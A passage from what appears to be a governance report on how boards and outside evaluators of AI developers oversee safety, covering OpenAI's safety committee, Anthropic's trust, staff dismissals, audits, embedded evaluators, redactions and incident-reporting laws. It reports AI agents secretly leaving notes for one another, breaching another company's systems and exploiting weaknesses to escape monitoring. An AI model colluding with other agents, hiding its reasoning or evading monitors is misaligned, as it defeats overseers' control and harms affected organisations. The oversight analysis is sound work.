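OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, the month it disbanded its Superalignment team, which had worked on keeping AI systems aligned with their intended objectives. Both of the team's leaders had just left, according to Carrier Management (2024). Altman sat on the committee until September, when OpenAI made it independent of management. OpenAI also promised the committee regular technical reports on current and future models, reports on monitoring after release, and the right to approve the framework of launch criteria.

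Its present powers come from the restructuring of October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition Not For Private Gain said the outcome still ran against OpenAI's charitable mission but was a substantial improvement on the company's original plan. In September 2026 the coalition checked how far OpenAI had complied with the terms. The table below adds one later appointment.

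| What the attorneys general secured | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Directors of the PBC may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions | The rule is in the company's charter; OpenAI has not published how it defines a safety or security decision |
| The SSC oversees safety practices and has a contractual right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety | OpenAI has not published the contract |
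| The SSC can require safeguards, including a halt to a release | It has formally requested two delays |
| The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, and may observe the PBC's board meetings | Zico Kolter holds the post |
| The PBC gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | OpenAI has not published the agreement; the coalition found no staff dedicated to oversight |
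| Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano has joined on these terms |

Kolter described the committee's record under oath on 12 May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. The requests for more information may matter more than the formal delays, since a company can often satisfy them by running a missing test. But in the testimony that the coalition cites, Kolter did not name the models or say why they were delayed or for how long. Executives may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because it has not yet asked them to give up much.

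The coalition worries mainly that the committee has too little capacity. Its members are part-time, and the Foundation had hired people for grants and general operations but, as far as outsiders could tell, nobody to help oversee the company. If five members each gave 20 hours a month, they would have 100 hours a month in total to cover all models, incidents and briefings. Staff at the imaginary developer in the earlier examples spend 200 hours a week just reading alerts.

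Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the Foundation had no staff dedicated to safety research because it was a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC ensured safety. He is right that a board can oversee safety without doing its own research, but it needs someone who can tell when the results it receives leave something out. A committee that relies on the PBC's staff for this is asking them to find fault with their own employer.

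The two boards also overlap almost completely. In September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Two directors who joined that summer, David Vélez and Robin Vince, served on both boards and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The overlap should legally matter less for safety than for other business, because directors must put the mission first on either board. But the same people might approve a revenue plan in one meeting and consider delaying the model it depends on in the next.

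Christiano's appointment addresses part of this criticism. He is an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI and later worked on AI standards for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he has joined its board and the SSC, and will attend the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. He is the committee's second member who is not responsible for the PBC's finances, and he could read a safety evaluation without help, but his appointment does not give the committee any staff. The members OpenAI named alongside Kolter in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

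OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but not whether anyone told the committee about the warnings that preceded it. An independent body is a sensible choice for this job if its members learned of the problem when the public did. If they heard earlier and let the tests continue, they would be overseeing an investigation of their own decision, and someone else should oversee it instead.

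On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI with questions about earlier incidents and argued that the company's conduct showed the need for mandatory independent audits (Blumenthal (2026)). He asked for answers by 24 September, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general also requires it to publish an annual report on its mission. The coalition asked OpenAI to use the first report, due around the end of October, to explain what the SSC knew and when it had used its powers. That report does not appear to be public yet.

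OpenAI's board could update the company's Preparedness Framework without waiting for anyone else. The framework predates the restructuring, so it doesn't describe the two boards or the Safety and Security Committee's power to require safeguards. An employee who reads it to find out who can stop a release would get an outdated answer.

### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic's board is less independent of management than the name of its Long-Term Benefit Trust might suggest. The terms became public on 26 October 2026 in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes how the company fills seven board seats.

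| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Shareholders, among whom the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates, but cannot appoint or remove the director without the consent of the board's nominating committee |

The founders should control the nominating committee. Anthropic says the trust elects a majority of the board, which is true only if you count the seventh seat. The business ethicist Kingston answered "Kinda" when asked whether the trust elects a majority.

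Suppose the three directors chosen by the trust want to halt a release and the three elected by shareholders do not, so the seventh director decides. The trust could replace its own three at any time, but it could replace the seventh only if the founders' committee agreed. This might make the seventh director the most independent person on the board, since neither side can easily remove them on its own. The founders' influence would be greatest when the seat is empty, because they could reject candidates until the trust nominated someone they liked.

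Companies on Nasdaq normally need independent directors to oversee nominations. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over its board makes it a "controlled company". It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the nominating committee, a body that limits the trust's power.

The founders vote through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven founders can therefore direct a majority of the shareholder vote, although all seven together own only about 10% of Anthropic. Two founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, approve the company's risk reports and help elect three of the directors who review them. Dario Amodei's sister, Daniela, chairs the board.

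Anthropic can defend this arrangement. Its founders left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI safely, and they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Outside shareholders might press for faster releases if they controlled the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic's filing warned investors it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. But the structure protects the founders' judgement whether it is good or bad. After OpenAI dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. That would be a drawback if the board ever needed to remove the chief executive over safety.

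The trust has five seats. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and other trustees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi sees the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule it. Choosing directors mostly requires judgement about people, but the trust also receives Anthropic's risk reports and has to approve them when the company relies on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous. A trustee without technical help would struggle to test that argument. According to the thesythesis.ai blog post *The Filing*, the trust can request an outside review of a risk report, which would provide that help.

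The trust cannot veto a release or dismiss the chief executive. It has to work through directors, and Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by La Nación, points out that it can't determine their everyday decisions. Replacing directors could take weeks, which might be soon enough to change a company's general approach but not to stop a launch that is days away.

The board itself can overrule management. When Anthropic filed, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he knows what it is like to delay a valuable product for lack of evidence. Neither man is an AI researcher, unlike Kolter and Christiano.

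Anthropic's directors regularly see risk reports and updates on alleged policy breaches, but no published rule entitles them to be told promptly about other incidents. Even with such a rule, they would not have learned of the April 2026 breach until someone looked for it, because the company itself missed the breach for about three months.

Outside shareholders will have little say in any of this, as a Los Angeles Times columnist complained in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but they may still influence the board indirectly. Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to buying computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and it must pay many of these bills whether or not it uses the computers. A director who votes to delay a model for three months will know that the bills are still due. Sarah Kreps,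 who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the structure's real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### Alphabet, Meta and the White House Accord

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have more conventional boards. No trust or nonprofit chooses their directors, and neither company appears to have published a rule giving a board committee the power to halt a model's release. Either board could in principle halt a release itself, because a board can overrule its managers on almost anything. But both boards also have to discuss many other matters, from advertising to antitrust cases, which leaves less time for problems with models.

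| | Who controls the election of directors | Who could stop a release over management's objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The SSC, or the board |
| Anthropic | The trust and the founders, as described above | The board |
| Alphabet | Shareholders; two founders have about half the votes | The board |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace |

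For years Meta resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Other shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg, so they could embarrass the company but couldn't force it to act. Meta has an independent Oversight Board whose rulings it must follow, but that board reviews decisions about content. None of its members sat on Meta's board of directors when The Verge compared it with OpenAI's committee in 2024.

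Google and Meta both signed the White House Accord, promising a board committee and an external auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic already had committees, so the committee promise could change more at Alphabet and Meta if they keep it, though nobody can enforce it.

The auditor's usefulness will depend on who hires it. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a listed American company has had to appoint, pay and oversee the firm that checks its accounts, because managers who can dismiss an auditor can put pressure on it. The Accord's safety auditors need the same protection. They should also be able to meet the committee without executives in the room. A committee of two part-time directors would need staff to follow up on what the auditors find.

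### A sample board paper

Management usually writes the papers directors read before a meeting. These papers typically open with progress and put problems near the end, so the meeting may be running late by the time directors discuss them. The paper below, for the safety committee of the imaginary developer's board, starts with unresolved warnings. It is set eight weeks after the weekly report shown earlier.

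The most important page for the committee is the list of unresolved warnings. The head of safety writes it, and the chief executive may add comments but not remove anything. A warning stays on the list until someone outside the responsible team has checked the fix or a named executive has accepted the risk in writing.

*Paper for the safety committee*

Four warnings remain open. The committee must decide today whether the company may launch its new model on schedule.

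| Open warning | Who raised it, and when | What management has done | Why it is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor does not examine 800,000 agent runs a week, mostly in the research cluster | Head of safety, eight weeks ago | Decided to cover the research cluster before other systems | The work is three weeks late, and the company has hired one of the four reviewers it needs |
| Agents in separate runs left notes for one another in a shared folder | On-call responder, 19 days ago | Paused the test, closed the folder and restarted two days later | Nobody knows why the agents did it; the responder objected to the restart |
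| The new model solved 39 of 50 hacking tasks, and the warning level is 40 | Testers, six days ago | Proposed to keep the launch date | The model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%, so it may already be past the warning level of 80% |
| Reviewers may be dismissing real alerts to clear a backlog | An anonymous employee, five weeks ago | Asked the reviewers' manager, who found no problem | Nobody outside the team has checked |

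*Decisions for the committee*

1. Whether to delay the launch by three weeks while outside experts test the model's hacking abilities. The head of safety recommends the delay. The chief executive opposes it, because the score is below the warning level and a delay would cost about $4 million in revenue.
2. Whether to stop agents in the research cluster from using shared storage until the monitor covers them. Researchers say this would slow their work by about a fifth.
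3. Whether to have someone from outside the company read 200 alerts that reviewers dismissed last month, chosen at random.

*Warnings closed since the last meeting*

Nine. Staff repaired and retested seven. The chief executive accepted the remaining risk in two, for reasons he gives on page 3.

*What management does not know*

Staff have not searched logs from before March, so there may be earlier cases of agents leaving notes. The monitoring figures on page 4 cover single agents only, and nobody has measured how often the monitor misses agents that work together.

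## Checking what leaders are told

In the sample board paper, the head of safety both lists the open warnings and approves restarts, so the list could omit their own mistakes even if nobody is dishonest. A manager who wrongly thinks an alert is harmless will probably leave it out of a summary. Directors who supervise that manager therefore need some information that the manager has not selected or reworded, and a chief executive needs the same about their subordinates. They can get it from staff who report to them without going through the manager, from internal auditors or from outside evaluators.

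### Reports from staff

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They can use it to report a good-faith belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in a report.

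This rule could have brought Blue Bell's contamination reports to its directors, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something odd while fixing a storage server may not qualify. The danger must also be very large, and someone at OpenAI who saw agents leaving one another notes in May 2026 might not have considered that a catastrophic risk.

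A quarterly report can also arrive too late. A warning filed at OpenAI in late May might not have reached directors until after the July breach. A company can go beyond the law by opening the reporting channel to all staff, accepting less serious concerns and sending urgent reports straight to a director. Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy already does some of this, because it covers breaches that don't threaten a catastrophe.

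Managers may guess who wrote an anonymous report, especially if it describes a log that only five people have read. Staff therefore also need protection once they have been identified. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against the same group of employees for reporting such dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law does not list outside evaluators among the people employees can safely report to.

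### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

The dispute began on 1 September, when the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Balesni said investigators named Greenblatt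 as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

Balesni, Korbak and Wang each describe a different reason for being fired from OpenAI. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had needed the access for an earlier task, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what she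 did wrong.

Korbak and two colleagues wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. The committee received their account without any manager editing it, but only after they had lost their jobs. They denied being the source of The Information's story and said OpenAI's handling of their dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to speak. They also said they had coordinated their dealings with outsiders with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded evaluators and to make sure people could still monitor its models.

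OpenAI denies that it fired the three researchers for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told reporters that all three had broken policies more than once, and that using Signal without approval was not the only reason for the firings. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader said the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

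The public evidence isn't enough to settle who is right. OpenAI has not identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, and the researchers can't easily prove they never shared a secret. Some of the messages that might have helped settle the dispute no longer exist. Both sides could also be partly right, because a company can punish a real violation more harshly when the employee is outspoken. Korbak says that disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If OpenAI's records showed that other employees had used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, its explanation would look weaker.

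SB 53 might protect some of what the researchers did. They say they warned colleagues inside OpenAI about new model designs that could make AI harder to understand and control. Those warnings could qualify for protection if the researchers had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger and raised it with someone with authority to investigate. A conversation with Greenblatt would not qualify merely because he worked on safety.

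Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, its remaining staff need to know what they may say. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but it is plausible, since people who don't know what they are allowed to say will usually say less than they could. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model design. OpenAI could give its staff a similar rule. Its board could also require managers to notify it before they dismiss anyone who has recently raised a safety concern, so that a director can ask for the evidence first.

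### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They look for problems nobody has reported, while an employee who sends in a warning usually knows about one problem. Auditors report to the board, normally through its audit committee, instead of to the managers whose work they examine.

*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, argues that AI companies should adopt internal audit from other industries. In the model he uses, the teams that build a product manage its risks, specialists such as a safety team support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. Schuett reasons that dangerous abilities can appear unnoticed, that the risks are hard to assess, and that developers did not seem to follow established practice in managing them. Auditors could find controls that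 don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and give whistleblowers a contact.

An auditor at OpenAI could have picked the alert of 27 June 2026 and asked the responders what they had found and whom they had told. A week later, the auditor could have asked the leaders of incident response what they knew about it. The leaders didn't know about the message board, so the gap between the two accounts would have been obvious before the tests restarted. This is one favourable example, and an auditor sampling a few alerts a month would probably have picked others.

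Cost is the weakest objection to such a team. Ten auditors at $500,000 a year each would cost the imaginary developer $5 million, or roughly 0.1% of its annual revenue of about $4.7 billion. The time engineers spend answering the auditors' questions is a larger burden, but a company could limit it by auditing a few controls each quarter.

Finding people with the right knowledge is harder. Someone who can tell whether a safety test was too easy could probably earn more building models, and might find that work more interesting. A company could borrow researchers from its safety team for six months, but they would be judging managers they might soon work for again. It could instead hire outside specialists for technical questions and leave the rest to permanent auditors. Much of the work, such as checking whether a warning reached the person named in the rules, needs more persistence than expertise.

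Internal auditors could also give a board too much confidence. They often check whether staff followed a procedure, which doesn't show whether the procedure is good. They are also employees, so they need a board committee that can protect their jobs and budget from executives. Schuett accepts that internal audit may not be enough and presents it as an obvious first step.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer has internal auditors who examine AI risk. Alphabet and Meta have internal auditors, but those auditors may never have tested a monitor for AI agents. Under the EU Code of Practice, developers should make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that their risk processes work. Companies that signed the Code may have assigned that job. Anthropic has an outside reviewer check roughly once a year whether it followed its own policy. That review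 checks some of the same things, but a yearly check would miss a problem like OpenAI's, which developed in less than two months.

### Outside evaluators

People who don't work for the company have less to fear from its managers but depend on them for access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside testers often get limited use of a model, limited information and little time, and that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with its systems and staff, can look at logs that managers would not have thought to send.

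Developers have often controlled what these outsiders publish. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post (METR, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people Reuters quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

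The companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. They have some reason to worry, because METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, according to its *Updates*. Precautions discussed in October included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both would reduce the risk of leaks, but staff may say less in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't compare it with others.

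The table compares three arrangements. CNA reported the terms of the pilot at OpenAI, and its article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives Anthropic's terms. The details of OpenAI's November agreements come mainly from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the company and its assessors at length.

| | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Four assessors at OpenAI, agreed 16 November |
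|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, for one researcher from each group; escorted, on OpenAI's devices | Offices, hardware and systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, for six people; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Differs by assessor; can include selected models, source code, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
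| Duration | 21 July to 11 August | Unclear | Four months for Apollo Research; unclear for METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Who receives findings | OpenAI received a 61-page report; the public received a broad summary | METR can publish without Anthropic's approval | Apollo will publish two reports; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings; METR and Transluce can also publish |
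| Who may redact | OpenAI; the researchers could not independently disclose its cuts | Anthropic, within narrow limits; METR may dispute cuts in public | OpenAI, for confidential information; Apollo may explain how cuts affect its conclusions |

The pilot found several weaknesses that could have let OpenAI's agents escape monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. The pilot mainly served OpenAI's managers, who received the full report. The public got a summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended.

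Anthropic gave METR much stronger rights to publish and can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. But METR can't examine the architecture of Anthropic's models, and the researchers OpenAI fired were worried about architecture. A new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so METR might confirm that Anthropic's monitoring works well today without seeing why it would work less well on the next model.

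METR's terms also don't apply to everyone who evaluates Anthropic. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after this review. A trial period is reasonable for an untested partner, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to make a good impression on the company it is judging.

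OpenAI's assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research will test whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tough tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and has preliminarily agreed to test its monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training, according to ITPro. Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they work and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which seems fair because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

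The field is so small that independence is difficult even when everyone behaves well. Balesni helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and METR has since hired Greenblatt. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. This is another reason for a board committee, rather than management, to choose the evaluators, though none of it shows bias.

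### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge

On 12 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators. News reports say he promised them "employee-like access". OpenAI did not mention this promise when it announced the November agreements, according to Mowshowitz. It said instead that the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

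The pledge did not define employee-like access, but METR offered a definition in October, before OpenAI announced its terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, under METR's definition, an evaluator should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. This is a sensible test because few employees can see everything. A safety researcher may never see customers' data, and Anthropic's agreement also has exclusions.

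OpenAI's arrangement with outside assessors partly passes this test. The assessors can receive source code, training data, unreleased models and monitoring records, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo falls short on contact with staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.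 A safety researcher on staff can ask a colleague on another team why a test restarted and read that week's discussion, but an assessor who needs approval for that conversation is likely to hear management's account first.

OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In its defence, the company says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

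Some of the critics have their own interests. Korbak, who called the pledge an "awkward overpromise", had just lost his job at OpenAI, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI. But the restrictions they cite appear in the published terms, which on an ordinary reading do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI could still meet the pledge, since it calls these agreements a first phase and Altman does not seem to have set a deadline.

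Boards should worry most about Apollo's rule that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager restarted a test over a responder's objection. If the objection was spoken and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company decide whether some of the hardest evidence to find becomes public.

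### What a redacted report can show

A redacted report can establish that a problem exists. If evaluators describe one way to evade a monitor, that finding is still valid even if ten others were removed. A redacted report is much weaker evidence that there are no problems, because readers don't know what the missing parts say.

Suppose evaluators try 20 ways to get past a monitor and eight work. The company removes six of the successful attempts from the report because publishing them would help attackers. Readers see two successes in 14 attempts, or 14%, when the true rate was 40%. If the report discloses the six removals, readers can work out that the rate was between 10% and 40%. If it can't mention them, readers will think the monitor is much better than it is. The company had a good reason for every cut, so a rule against removing findings because they are unfavourable would not have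 prevented the problem.

Evaluators who have seen the full version of a report can judge whether its redactions are reasonable. After reading Anthropic's unredacted 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR said the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. It gave no such assurance about Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR did not consider whether the company was right to leave out certain evidence. Readers can rely on that review for METR's opinion of the evidence it saw, but not for assurance that the omissions were reasonable. Redactions also prevent other experts from checking the evaluators' reasoning, as happened with much of the evidence in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed.

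Statements about redactions may not cover other kinds of editing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions about the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters. The researchers said their main conclusions survived. Both accounts can be true, but a busy executive may read only the opening page, so moving a warning from there to page 30 could change what they do.

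Directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so the fear of helping rivals is no reason to give them only the redacted public version of an evaluator's report. A board committee could require evaluators to send the full report to the committee and management at the same time. The published accounts of these three arrangements don't mention such a requirement, and OpenAI has not said whether its Safety and Security Committee read the 61-page report from the pilot.

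## Reporting incidents to affected organisations and governments

An organisation that an AI agent has broken into can't wait weeks to be told, because the hole the agent used may still be open. California, New York and the European Union have set deadlines for reporting some incidents to the authorities. A company will meet these deadlines only if news of an incident reaches the staff responsible for reporting it in time.

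### What a deadline demands of a company

Suppose one of the imaginary developer's agents breaks into another company's server, and a responder reads the alert at 6 pm on a Friday. If the law allows 72 hours, the notice is due at 6 pm on Monday. If the responder, the head of safety, the lawyers and the chief executive each spend just one day on it in turn, the notice goes out on Tuesday evening, a day late.

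The company therefore has to decide in advance who can declare an incident. The on-call responder is the best choice, for the same reason that they are the best choice to stop a run. If only an executive can declare an incident, the reporting period may not start until somebody gets the executive's attention. The head of safety could still withdraw the responder's declaration, in writing and with a reason.

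The company must also decide when an incident counts as discovered. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident but doesn't define the word. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face breach to its agents on 20 July 2026. A day earlier, its responders had traced an attack on OpenAI's own systems to the same test, and on 27 June they had seen agents sharing notes. A company that starts counting when its lawyers decide an event meets the legal definition could have weeks longer to report than one that starts at the first credible alert. Starting at the alert is safer, because a regulator who later reads the logs will see it.

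OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework puts the search for a root cause before the decision on whether to report an incident. Staff who followed that order strictly could miss a two-day deadline, because finding a root cause can take weeks. A better rule would let a lawyer and the head of safety approve a short notice, which would go out automatically if neither objected within a day. The chief executive should see the notice, but their absence shouldn't delay it.

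### The rules in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the state's rules for reporting incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the European rules for companies that have signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law define an incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

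New York gives companies less time to report an incident. They have 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) adds that a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the state's final amendments of March 2026 kept this limit.

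| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| What counts as an incident | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law. The Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
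| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that it occurred, or reasonably believes so | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, including a reasonably likely suspicion |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
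| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | The state, through a new office in its Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

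The details of New York's requirements may still change because the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Companies learn about an incident gradually, so the European timetable lets them leave gaps in the first report as long as they note what is missing. They update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. SB 53 requires little more in the initial report than the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The company may amend that report later but doesn't have to.

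The penalties also differ greatly in size. A $1 million fine equals about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue at that rate would be nearly $1 billion. California therefore relies mostly on companies' willingness to comply and on the embarrassment a lawsuit would cause.

The public can't easily check whether developers comply. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

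Neither SB 53 nor the Code's section on incident reporting requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered. A developer could meet every deadline in the table while that organisation learns of the incident only from a regulator, or never learns of it.

### The Medicare portal

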